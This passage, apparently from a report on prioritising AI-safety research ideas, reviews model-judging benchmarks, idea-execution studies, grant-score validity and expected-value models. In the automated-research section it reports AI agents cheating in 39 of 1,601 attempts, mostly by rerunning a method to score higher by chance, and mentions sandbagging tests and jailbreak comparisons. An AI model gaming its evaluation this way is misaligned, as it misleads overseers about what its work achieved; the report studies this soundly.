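The comparison with people, 60% against 77%, is also less clear than it looks. A commenter on Baig and colleagues' post objected that the researchers discussed their judgements and the models did not. One of the team replied that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after discussion. When the team removed every pair of proposals that included one of the four most frequent, the human estimate fell to about 70% and Fable 5 scored 62%. The 52 remaining pairs were too few to be sure of an eight-point gap.

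### Where the models go wrong

Some models' answers depended on the order of the two proposals. Swapping the proposals changed Qwen3.7-Max's stated probability by 25 percentage points on average, though repeating the question in the same order also changed it by 16 points. Fable 5's stated probability changed by only 4 points in either case. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to be less accurate, even after Baig and colleagues averaged the answers from both orders.

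A more serious bias was that models favoured proposals that answered the question well, although they, like the researchers, were told to judge the idea itself. When two proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations rested mainly on how well each one answered it, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Fable 5 agreed with the researcher on 69% of pairs from different questions but only 31% of pairs from the same question. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on same-question pairs by an average of 17 points, although there were only 18 such pairs. If a funder shows a model its call for proposals, the model's judgments might have the same bias, and applicants could benefit from repeating the call's wording.

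The team also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. Each model's judgments of importance correlated strongly with its own overall preferences (0.56 to 0.83) but only weakly with the researchers' (0.07 to 0.23). Its judgments of novelty correlated with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but almost not at all with its own.

Tractability ratings correlated negatively with the preferences of both models and researchers, mostly between −0.3 and −0.4. Both tended to prefer the proposal that the model rated harder to complete. An ICE score built from these ratings would reward ease and so move the ranking away from the researchers' choices. The researchers may have undervalued practical work, or the easiest proposals may have been dull, but TASTE can't distinguish between these explanations.

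Examples of earlier judgements helped only some models. Given both examples and the scoring instructions, Kimi K3 reached 66%, while Opus 5 fell to 41%. The models' explanations often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. If a funder trains a model on past decisions, the model could closely imitate the reviewers' habits, including the bad ones.

### Letting a model score a list

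These results are a poor basis for having a model rank 300 ideas and funding the top 20. The benchmark contains only pairs that a researcher considered clearly different, but many pairs in a real list would be closer. A model that gets 60% of the clear cases right will probably do worse on the close ones.

Related tests raise similar doubts. *TastyBench* (2025) asked models to predict how quickly papers would gain citations and found that leading models did badly, although it suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of good judgement. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,099 machine-learning proposals to test whether models can recognise sound methods. Its labels come from conference reviewers' scores, so reviewer disagreement is a concern there too, and a project with sound methods can still be unimportant.

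People may not be much better at such a task when they work alone and quickly. Baig and colleagues also had researchers compare model-written proposals with paraphrased human ones, without asking them how confident they were or having them discuss their choices. Each kind won about half the time, and the researchers agreed with each other only about half the time. In December 2025, the team entered two model-written proposals, picked from 40, in a real selection round for Anthropic's fellowship. One came last and the other 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that a model had written them.

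For now, a model is more useful for reducing the human errors found through discussion. It can check whether a reviewer has misread a proposal, look for earlier work, and point out confusing passages. If a team wants scores from a model, it should ask for each criterion separately, run comparisons in both orders, and hide the question when both proposals answer the same one. It should also have people read a sample of the low-scoring ideas without seeing the scores.

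## Predicted value compared with results once ideas are carried out

TASTE used researchers' own preferences as the right answers, so it could not show whether their judgements were accurate. A few studies, mostly outside AI safety, have compared advance ratings of ideas with the results of carrying them out.

### Carrying out 43 ideas

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) is the most direct test. It used research ideas that reviewers had rated in an earlier study. Human experts had written 19 of them, and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model several generations behind today's, had written 24. All the ideas were new ways of prompting language models, and six concerned safety.

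The team recruited 43 researchers, asked which topics they preferred, and gave each one a random idea from those topics without saying where it came from. If the researchers had chosen for themselves, they would probably have picked the ideas that looked best. They had three months and spent an average of 103 hours each, then submitted their code and a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts, who didn't know the source of the ideas either, then wrote four or five reviews of each project.

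The table gives the average scores, from 1 to 10, before and after the researchers carried out the ideas.

| Criterion | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four criteria before they were carried out, but lower afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on each criterion. The human ideas' final lead is less certain, since none of the final differences is statistically significant when each project counts as one data point. The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, but weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

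The early ratings were also a poor guide to which ideas within each group would do best. The correlation between overall scores before and after the ideas were carried out was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. For excitement scores, it was 0.21 and −0.32. The groups are small, so the 95% intervals for the overall-score correlations are wide, at about −0.3 to 0.6 for human ideas and −0.5 to 0.3 for AI ideas.

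Disagreement among reviewers would make any real link between ratings given before and after the ideas were carried out look weaker. If the average ratings had a reliability of 0.5 at both stages, the correlation would be only √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5 even if the underlying judgements matched perfectly. The ratings may have had some predictive value, but a funder could not have relied on them to choose among these 43 ideas.

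### What the first reviewers missed

Si and colleagues compared reviewers' comments from before and after the ideas were carried out. The earlier reviewers often assumed that a method would work. One wrote that an idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. The later reviewers could see the results and also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and high computing costs.

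Funders can make the same mistake by reading impact ratings as forecasts. The ratings assume success, so a high rating can be correct even for an idea that will probably fail. Asking separately about the chance of success avoids this confusion, but the answers can still be wrong. The first reviewers rated expected effectiveness separately, and the AI ideas' scores still fell by almost two points once the ideas were carried out.

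Six AI proposals also involved recruiting people to judge a model's outputs, which the researchers could not afford, so they used automatic scoring instead. In one case, the human study had been a major reason for the idea's high excitement scores. The scores of AI ideas still fell significantly more than those of human ideas when Si and colleagues left out all six.

Poor execution is an unlikely explanation. Researchers spent less time on the AI ideas (94 hours against 113), but reviewers gave both groups' code the same average score and found the projects about equally faithful to the original proposals.

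A funder should therefore be wary of ranking AI-written and human-written proposals in a single list. The gap may be smaller for newer models, or larger if they have improved more at writing persuasive proposals than at finding methods that work.

### Choosing the better of two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, studied a narrower question with an objective answer: which of two ideas for the same goal will score better on most of a set of benchmarks. For example, the ideas might be two ways of jailbreaking a model (getting it to ignore its safeguards).

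They took pairs of ideas from conference papers and removed the results from the descriptions. They then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, gave it a tool for finding earlier papers, and tested it on another 1,585. Every test pair included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's original training data ended. They also asked experts in natural language processing to judge 45 of the test pairs, with five experts per pair, each taking about nine minutes.

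| Who predicted | Pairs | Correct | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 45 | 48.9% | 35–63% |
| Best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards | 45 | 60.0% | 45–73% |
| Trained system, same pairs | 45 | 64.4% | 50–77% |
| Trained system, full test | 1,585 | 77.0% | 75–79% |
| GPT-4.1 without the extra training | 1,585 | about 52% | 49–54% |
| Trained system, unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% | 47–78% |

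The experts did no better than chance. Each expert agreed with the majority on 75% of pairs, but five people guessing at random would agree with their majority 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards it. The trained system got seven more pairs right than the experts did, which is promising but could be luck.

Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the ideas in both orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Guessing at random each time would score only 25% under this rule, so their conclusion that ordinary models are no better than random guessing is a little harsh. GPT-4.1's 52% may reflect unstable answers as well as a lack of knowledge.

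The trained system could also have used a shortcut, such as picking the newer idea, since papers usually report that their new method beats older ones. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy changed little when the older idea was the better one. They also had a model suggest hundreds of other possible shortcuts. Across these, the system was right on average 81% of the time when the shortcut pointed to the better idea and 69% when it pointed to the worse one. Shortcuts may therefore have helped, but they don't explain the whole result.

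The unpublished ideas came from Si and colleagues' project, and each was paired with an existing method. The system picked the better one in 21 of 33 pairs, which could be luck. If the new ideas usually lost, always picking the existing method could have worked just as well.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that smaller trained models can match or beat leading ones at a similar task, but says its experiments do not yet show how much such a model helps people make a shortlist.

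Even a perfect system of this kind would predict only measured performance, not how much an idea reduces risk. Risk reduction also depends on how deployed models behave and whether developers adopt the method. Given two jailbreaks, the system would pick the stronger one even if it was more useful to attackers than to defenders.

It also compares only ideas with the same goal. The invented team's ideas A (a test for deliberate underperformance), B (a method for reading a model's goals) and C (a repeat of a monitoring result) have no benchmark in common. A reliable predictor might estimate the chance that each idea succeeds, but the team would still have to guess each idea's value.

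### Ideas that fail controlled experiments

Software companies have far more results to compare with their expectations. In a controlled online experiment, a company shows a new version of a page to randomly chosen users and the old version to others, then compares their behaviour. *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (Kohavi, Crook and colleagues, 2009) reports that only about a third of the ideas tested improved the measure they were meant to improve. Another third made no significant difference, and the rest made it worse. According to Bing (2013), fewer than a third of such experiments succeed, and the rate is lower for products that are already well optimised, such as Microsoft's search engine, Bing.

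People were also bad at guessing the results. Kohavi et al. asked coworkers to predict the outcomes of eight finished experiments, with three possible answers for each. More than 200 people replied and got an average of 2.3 right, slightly below the 2.7 expected from random guessing. But the quiz was meant to convince people that they couldn't predict results, so the team may have picked surprising cases.

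The success rate may also underestimate how often ideas succeed overall, because teams tend to run experiments when they are less sure an idea will work. Kohavi and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains much. At Amazon, where it was common to test every new feature, fewer than half succeeded.

Safety researchers can't assume that a third of their own ideas will work, because most online experiments test small changes to an existing product, and success means a measurable change in what users do. The chance of success may be much higher than a third for a repeat of a published result and much lower for a new theory. A failed research project can also produce useful knowledge.

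Competent people can choose an idea, build it and still be wrong about whether it helps. A safety team can check for this by recording its predicted chances of success and comparing them with its results. If it usually predicts 80% but only a third of its projects succeed, it could move its next 80% estimate halfway towards its record, to about 57%. A team with only a few finished projects could use the record of similar projects elsewhere.

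Kohavi and colleagues also point out that a team that launches ten untested ideas may gain little overall, because the harmful ones cancel out the good ones. If it tests all ten and keeps only the three or four that work, it gains much more. Harmful ideas can offset good ones in safety research too, since training a model to avoid one failure can make another worse.

### Do grant scores predict output?

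Research on grants has found more evidence that reviewers can predict results. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a 2015 analysis of about 130,000 NIH grants. Among funded grants, a review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer patents. These differences remained after the analysis accounted for applicants' previous work, so the scores contained information that a list of publications did not.

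*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better. On this scale, 0 is best, and the NIH seldom funds applications that score worse than 20. Scores explained only about 1% of the variation in citations among these grants. In a random pair with one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score only about 54% of the time. Of the grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

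The two results are compatible, partly because Fang and colleagues looked at a narrower range of scores. A narrow range lowers the correlation between scores and results, just as it lowered reviewers' measured reliability on the strongest biomedical applications. If r is the correlation across all applications, the correlation within a group selected by score is:

r′ = ru ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here u is the standard deviation of scores in the selected group divided by the standard deviation in the whole group. If scores follow a normal distribution and a funder accepts the top fifth, u is about 0.47. A correlation of 0.4 across all applications then falls to 0.2 among the funded ones, even though the reviewers are equally good in both cases.

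Fang and colleagues' result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09. Under the same assumptions, the correlation across all applications would be about 0.19, which is still weak, so the narrow range explains only part of the contrast.

The 2015 analysis measured average differences, while Fang and colleagues examined how well scores separate individual grants. In their data, a score ten points worse was associated with 96 fewer citations on average, but a grant's actual total typically differed from its predicted total by about 600. A trend of this size is easy to detect across 100,000 grants, but it is almost useless for choosing between two of them.

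A smaller study, *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures*, found a similar pattern in 227 funded applications. The better-scoring half received significantly more citations, but citation counts varied greatly among applications with similar scores.

Citations are also an imperfect measure of success. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* suggests that fame may help explain why the top 2% of scores do predict output, since well-known scientists can attract both good reviews and citations. All three studies followed only funded applications.

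Scores are therefore more useful for removing weak applications than for ranking strong ones. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the top 20% and the funder could choose among those at random or according to its priorities. A safety funder could do the same, for example by choosing shortlisted projects that cover different risks rather than those with slightly higher scores.

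### When running ideas is better than ranking them

If a test uses few enough resources, a team can try many ideas without first predicting which will work. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (also published as *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*), by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes an August 2026 study that did this. It covered ten alignment failures, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false belief.

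For each failure, five AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the model on three to five safety benchmarks and checked that it had not lost too much general ability. The agents could see one another's results and build on them. They tried roughly 150 methods per failure.

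Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, but couldn't revise it after seeing results. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception, the AI methods closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, averaged across several runs, while the human proposals closed 20%.

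This shows how much a team can gain from testing when tests are fast. It does not show that AI agents have better ideas than people, because the agents could learn from about 150 attempts and the researchers had one each. Chen and colleagues say they do not treat it as a direct comparison.

Ranking would have made little sense here because, by a rough calculation, trying a method could cost less than having someone judge whether it was worth trying. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960, or about $6.40 per method, plus half an hour of computing time for training. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, having one researcher spend ten minutes on each proposal, about as long as in TASTE, would cost $25 per proposal.

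In Si and colleagues' study, each idea cost about $2,700 in researcher payments, before computing costs. At that price, several hours of review could be worthwhile even if they only modestly improved the choice of ideas.

Choosing a starting point by hand did not help the agents either. Chen and colleagues began 30 new runs with a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups performed about equally well. However, all the runs used the same survey of earlier research, and agents often settled on popular methods. The agents' proposals on sycophancy used the same basic technique 98% of the time.

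When many ideas are tried, the best result is partly luck. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only through measurement error, the highest score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above average. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had rerun the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance.

They therefore also tested the leading methods on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on this benchmark too. Any team that runs many ideas needs a second test like this, because the first scores will exaggerate how good the winner is.

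A quick test can also miss harm it was not designed to detect. The reported methods passed the check on general ability, but the models' instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check usually rejected only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points, because smaller ones could be measurement error.

### Safety questions without a quick test

Some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in earlier models for anyone to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that these could become dangerous in more capable models. An automated search can't reduce a failure that nobody can yet score, so someone first has to decide which missing test is worth building. Idea A, the test for deliberate underperformance, is one of these missing tests. If it worked, later teams could use it to compare many possible fixes.

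Other failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days. If each trial takes two days instead of the half hour in Chen and colleagues' experiment, the same equipment can complete only about a hundredth as many. When failures are rare, a team needs many trials to tell whether a fix has worked. Ranking matters more here because the team can test only a few ideas.

The hardest cases are questions where people can't reliably recognise a correct answer. Chen and colleagues give the examples of supervising systems whose work people can't easily check and getting a model to reveal what it knows. Bowkis and colleagues warn that automated research on such questions could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Carrying out more ideas would then produce more plausible answers without showing which were right, and developers could wrongly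 conclude that a system was safe.

Idea B, the method for reading a model's goals, faces this problem. The pilot on a small model with a known goal could quickly rule out versions that don't work at all, but nobody knows for certain what goals a large model trained in the ordinary way has, so the method's results on such a model can't be checked in the same way.

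## Expected-value models: the Center for AI Safety and Rethink Priorities

A team that can't quickly test an idea can still estimate its value. An expected-value model replaces a single guess about impact with several narrower ones, such as the chance that a method works and the chance that anyone adopts it.

### A chain of guesses

For a safety research idea, the calculation can look like this:

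value per month = chance of success × chance that someone uses the result × harm then avoided × share that would not have happened anyway ÷ months of work

Each factor is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so the second is the chance that developers will use the test if it works. The share removes any benefit that would have come without the team, for example because another group was about to publish the same test.

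The invented team's "value if successful" combined the three middle factors. The table separates them, again with made-up numbers.

| Idea | Chance of success | Chance of use | Harm avoided (units) | Share not happening anyway | Expected value (units) | Months | Value per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: test for deliberate underperformance | 40% | 50% | 200 | 50% | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| B: reading goals from a model's internals | 5% | 20% | 20,000 | 50% | 100 | 10 | 10 |
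| C: repeat of a monitoring result | 80% | 80% | 25 | 50% | 8 | 2 | 4 |

Idea B, which had by far the lowest ICE score, now comes first. But its lead depends on the 5% chance of success. At 2.5% B ties with A, and at 1% it is worth only 2 units per month and comes last. Few researchers could say confidently which of these probabilities is right for a method nobody has tried.

Value per month is a good guide only if the team can put its spare months to equally good use. With a budget of 10 months and no other ideas, the team can choose B, worth 100 units, or A and C together, worth 28 units with four months left over. B is then the better choice as long as its chance of success is above 1.4%.

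Errors also multiply along the chain. If each of the four guesses is typically off by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, their product is typically off by a factor of 3^√4 = 9. B's value could then easily be anywhere from about 1 to 90 units per month. Splitting one guess into four doesn't make the total accurate, but it lets the team check specific guesses, for instance by asking developers whether they would use the test in idea A.

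The chain above leaves out the possibility that a project makes things worse. Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk about research at Rethink Priorities, includes it by using the chance that a project has any effect on risk, the chance that the effect is good, and the size of good and bad effects. In one scenario, a project has a 20% chance of any effect, and 55% of effects are good. If bad effects are half as large as good ones, the expected benefit is 0.2 × (0.55 − 0.45 × 0.5), or 6.5% of the size of a good effect. It falls to 2% if bad effects are as large as good ones. Leaving out bad effects would give 11%.

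### Research years at the Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, commissioned expected-value models in 2023 to compare programmes that bring people into safety research or change what they work on. The models use the quality-adjusted research year (QARY) as their unit. One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability for the machine-learning field and at peak productivity. The scientist works on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making models withstand inputs designed to fool them.

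*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* gives the formula for each participant, which covers the 60 years after the programme starts:

QARYs = ∫₀⁶⁰ (research time × researcher type × ability × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

A programme's benefit is the QARYs expected with it minus those expected without it. In a simplified example, a $200,000 programme supports 10 undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. Those who do would work for 58 years on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness, instead of one with no relevance. The programme's expected benefit is 10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million.

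The full models use many more guesses. An hour of a professor's research counts as much as 10 hours of a scientist's, while an hour from an engineer or a PhD student counts as a tenth of a scientist's hour. Research on trojans, hidden behaviours that a trigger can switch on in a model, counts as 10 times as relevant as research on adversarial robustness. Research a year from now counts for 20% less than research today, because CAIS thinks early work has more influence on a growing field.

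| Programme | Cost | Extra QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, 10 days for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
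| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| For comparison: a talented scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| For comparison: a talented PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The social event scores highest because it cost about $15 per participant. That implies roughly 350 people and 0.4 extra research years for each, a surprisingly large benefit from one event. CAIS counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes, and assumed that attending would shift their later research very slightly towards topics it considers important. This adds up to a large total over hundreds of careers, many of them professors'. CAIS based the size of the shift on practitioners' opinions and acknowledged that this was not a robust method for such an important input. It also didn't recommend spending everything on socials, which are harder to scale up than workshops or prizes.

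These headline results are single figures without error ranges, but CAIS tested how sensitive they were to the inputs. For the student programmes, large changes to labour costs, fixed costs and job prospects each changed the results by less than a factor of about three, but switching between two plausible views of how relevant different topics are could change a programme's estimated benefit a thousandfold. A thousandfold range centred, on a log scale, on the stipends' 340 QARYs per $1 million would run from about 11 to 11,000.

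The discount rate matters most when comparing students with working researchers. At CAIS's rate, one research year today is worth six research years eight years from now. For someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year because future models will be better to study, a research year today is worth only 0.23 of one eight years from now. The rate also changes the ranking among the student programmes, where the student group ranks first at very high discount rates and ties for last at very low ones.

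The comparison with direct funding depends on another large guess. CAIS assumed that the funded scientist had 10 times average ability, while the students' mean ability was close to average. If the scientist had average ability, direct funding would produce about 17 QARYs per $1 million, a twentieth of the figure for stipends, but at 100 times average ability it would produce 1,700, more than any student programme.

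CAIS chose not to convert QARYs into an amount of risk reduced. Converting them would have made programmes easier to compare with other kinds of work, but would have required strong assumptions about how research leads to safer AI. A programme's organisers can find out fairly soon how many participants go into research and what they study, but not how much those participants reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

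The available estimates of risk reduction support this choice. According to Clatterbuck, researchers surveyed typically estimate that an effective project lowers existential risk by 0.1 to 10 basis points per $1 billion (one basis point is 0.01%). That range is wide enough to affect real decisions. Her colleague Laura Duffy counted only benefits over the next 180 years or less and found that projects below about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion were roughly as cost-effective as a leading malaria charity, while projects that reduced risk much more were 10 to 50 times as cost-effective.

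However, CAIS still had to guess about impact, because the relevance factor is largely a judgement about which research prevents the most harm. It modelled an imaginary prize similar to the trojan competition, but with $15,000 less prize money and a topic it rated 100 times as relevant as adversarial robustness. The estimate rose from 390 to 9,900 QARYs per $1 million. Funders who disagree about which topics matter will therefore get different estimates, even if they agree on the facts about the programmes.

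### Valuing research by the decisions it changes

Rethink Priorities' 2023 cross-cause model compares projects in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of existential risks. One part of the model values research projects by how much they improve other people's spending, but it covers only research on global health and animal welfare.

*A model estimating the value of research influencing funders* sets out the method, which comes down to:

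value of research = chance that a funder changes course × money moved each year × (1 ÷ new cost per unit of good − 1 ÷ old cost per unit of good) × years of credit

One example measures benefit in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) prevented, where one DALY is equivalent to the loss of one year of full health. A report has a 90% chance of finding something the funder should act on, and the funder then has a 30% chance of acting, so the overall chance is 27%. If it acts, the funder switches from grants that prevent one DALY for $1,000 to grants that do so for $100. The other figures imply that it would move about $950,000 a year. Weighted by the 27% chance, that money would prevent about 257 DALYs through the old grants and 2,565 through the new ones. After allowing for a 1% chance that the advice is wrong, the expected gain is 2,262 DALYs.

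The project costs $115,000, including about $45,000 for finding a funder. The research therefore prevents a DALY for about $50, half the cost per DALY of the programme it recommends. The figure is lower because it includes the project's cost but not the grant money, which the funder would have spent anyway.

The last term, years of credit, accounts for the fact that the funder might have made the same change later. The example uses one year; two would double the result. Rethink Priorities considers this one of the hardest inputs to estimate, along with the chance that a funder will act on a report. The calculation leaves out the funder's cost of winding down one programme and starting another.

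The method suits research about priorities, such as the IAPS survey, better than technical safety research, because a new way of detecting deception does not simply move money from one known programme to a better one. Technical teams can still use the idea of years of credit. They can ask how much sooner their result will arrive because of their work, instead of guessing what share of the benefit would not have happened anyway. If another group would build idea A's test a year later, the team should take credit for only one year of its benefits.

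### When the most extreme outcomes decide

The cross-cause model estimates the value of reducing existential risk directly, but for general projects rather than particular research ideas. Users enter a range for each uncertain input, and the model runs 150,000 simulations with values drawn at random from those ranges. In each simulation the project may succeed, achieve nothing or backfire. The model averages the results.

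When Rethink Priorities ran the model for existential risk with a long future, the average kept switching between positive and negative. It became stable only after billions of simulations, because most of the value came from very rare outcomes in which humanity survived and spread widely through space. An outcome with a one-in-a-million chance, for example, has an 86% chance of never appearing in 150,000 simulations. More computing power can fix that problem, but users still have to decide how large the rare outcomes could be and how likely they are.

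No organisation appears to have published a model from 2025 or 2026 that estimates the expected value of individual safety research ideas. The closest is Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model, which compares whole funds. Rethink Priorities launched it in May 2026 with a pooled fund for donors, and included Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund, which supports AI safety work. The pooled fund distributed more than $700,000 in its first round, according to Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*.

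Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* shows how strongly the results depend on extreme outcomes. The first column of scores in the table is the ordinary expected value. The second gives less weight to the best 2.5% of outcomes, falling to 1% of full weight at the 99th percentile and zero at the 99.9th. Both count benefits to humans far into the future and exclude animals.

| Fund | Ordinary expected value | With the best outcomes discounted |
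|---|---|---|
| AI safety (Longview) | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| Biosecurity (Sentinel Bio) | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Global health (GiveWell) | 20,024 | 19,796 |

The AI fund's score goes from a large positive number to a large negative one, while the global health score barely changes. The model allows for AI safety work that backfires, and without the best outcomes, the harmful simulations outweigh the remaining good ones. If a donor is unsure which column to use and averages the two scores, weighted by how much they believe in each approach, the AI fund's average is positive only if they put at least about 96% of the weight on the first column.

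This is weak evidence that funding AI safety does harm. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes the 2.5% threshold as a judgement call and says the effects of specific projects on extinction risk are also uncertain. But the result shows that a model with detailed data about many funds can still depend mainly on one choice about how to treat unlikely successes. A team estimating idea B faces a small version of the same choice, since all of B's value comes from a 5% chance.

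### The optimizer's curse

The highest of many estimates is partly due to luck. If ten ideas are all worth 10 units and the team's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 4, the team will typically pick an idea estimated at about 16 units and get only 10. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. It favours ideas with little evidence behind them, because their estimates have the largest errors.

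In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that donors should correct for such errors with Bayesian reasoning, a form of shrinkage that starts from what similar projects are usually worth. If the values of similar ideas follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ², and an estimate x has a normally distributed error with variance σ², the corrected estimate is:

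μ + (x − μ) × τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

For example, suppose safety ideas are worth 2 units per month on average, with a variance of 4. B's estimate is 10, but it is based on little evidence, so its error variance is 16. It keeps 4 ÷ (4 + 16) = 20% of its distance from the average and shrinks to 3.6. A's estimate of 5 and C's estimate of 4 each have an error variance of 1, so they keep 80% of their distance and shrink to 4.4 and 3.6 respectively. A now ranks first, with B and C tied behind it.

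This ranking depends on how much the team thinks ideas differ in value. If the variance among ideas is 8 instead of 4, A and B tie at about 4.7, and above 8, B leads again. So people who believe a few research ideas are far more valuable than the rest should shrink high estimates less. The team can't look up the right variance, because nobody has measured the value of a large set of finished safety projects.

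ICE's confidence factor is the same correction with an average of zero. Setting μ = 0 in the formula leaves:

x × τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

The fraction lies between 0 and 1, so it can serve as the confidence factor, with the estimate x as impact. Their product is 2 for B and 4 for A. Using zero as the average can also reverse a ranking. For example, a well-tested idea with an estimate of 3 and an error variance of 1 scores 2.4 when the average is zero, which is above B's 2. With an average of 2, it scores 2.8, below B's 3.6.

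An average of zero makes sense where ideas often do harm as well as good, as in Microsoft's online experiments. It is too low where even an ordinary project usually produces something useful. ICE users rarely calculate their confidence ratings from error variances, so the accuracy of the correction usually depends on their guesses.

CAIS did something similar to shrinkage when it rated students' ability. It accepted that researchers' ability might appear to differ greatly, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, once their publications were known, but doubted that anyone could predict these differences so early. It therefore gave the undergraduates and high-school students average ability ratings between about 0.9 and 1.1.

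### What a pilot is worth

After shrinkage, B has a lower estimate than A, but there is still about a one-in-three chance that B is the better idea. This makes B a good candidate for a pilot, and the value of information measures how much the pilot is worth.

Suppose a project costs 10 units and has a 10% chance of producing 60. Its expected benefit is 6, so carrying it out loses 4 units on average. Now suppose a pilot costing 1 unit shows with certainty whether the project will work. The team continues only if it will, which happens one time in ten and gains 60 − 10 = 50 units. Starting with the pilot is therefore worth 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4 units on average, which makes the project worth starting. The information is worth 5 units, which is the most the team should pay for the pilot.

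Real pilots make mistakes. If this one gives a positive result for 80% of projects that would work and 20% of those that would not, the plan is worth only 1.2 units. If it gives a positive result for 40% of those that would not, the plan loses 0.6 units, because the team spends too much money on false positives.

The invented team could run its pilot as the first month of B. If the pilot fails, the team has nine months left, enough for both A and C. If the pilot were perfectly accurate, this plan would be worth 0.05 × 2,000 + 0.95 × 28 = 127 units, compared with 100 for going straight ahead with B. If the pilot detected only 80% of the failures but never ruled out a working method, the plan would still be worth 121 units.

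Wrongly rejecting a good method would do much more damage. If the pilot also missed half of the methods that work, the plan would be worth only 72 units, less than skipping the pilot. The team should therefore give B an easy first test and drop it only if it clearly fails.

### Are explicit models worth the trouble?

The main argument for these models is that critics can dispute one assumption at a time, changing an input to see whether the decision changes. Rethink Priorities argues that, without a model, it is practically impossible to keep moral values, attitudes to risk and factual estimates in your head and apply them consistently when choosing between very different causes.

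Readers could question the CAIS models in more detail than they could have questioned an unexplained recommendation to fund student stipends. One asked how one year of a scientist's work could be worth 84 research years. The answer was that CAIS had multiplied 10 times average ability by 10 times the usual relevance, then reduced the resulting 100 slightly for time and productivity. Another reader searched the published code and couldn't find the basis for the tenfold ability figure.

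Explicit assumptions can still be badly chosen. CAIS called its own inputs "first-pass guesses", often made second-hand after a moment's thought. It had not discussed its Atlas Fellowship inputs with the fellowship's main organisers, who were too busy. Rethink Priorities warns that replacing ignorance with a range of numbers can create false confidence, since the range is often somewhat arbitrary. Its 2023 model also draws each input independently, although some are probably related. If projects are more likely to backfire in futures where humanity expands fastest, the value of reducing existential risk could become strongly negative.

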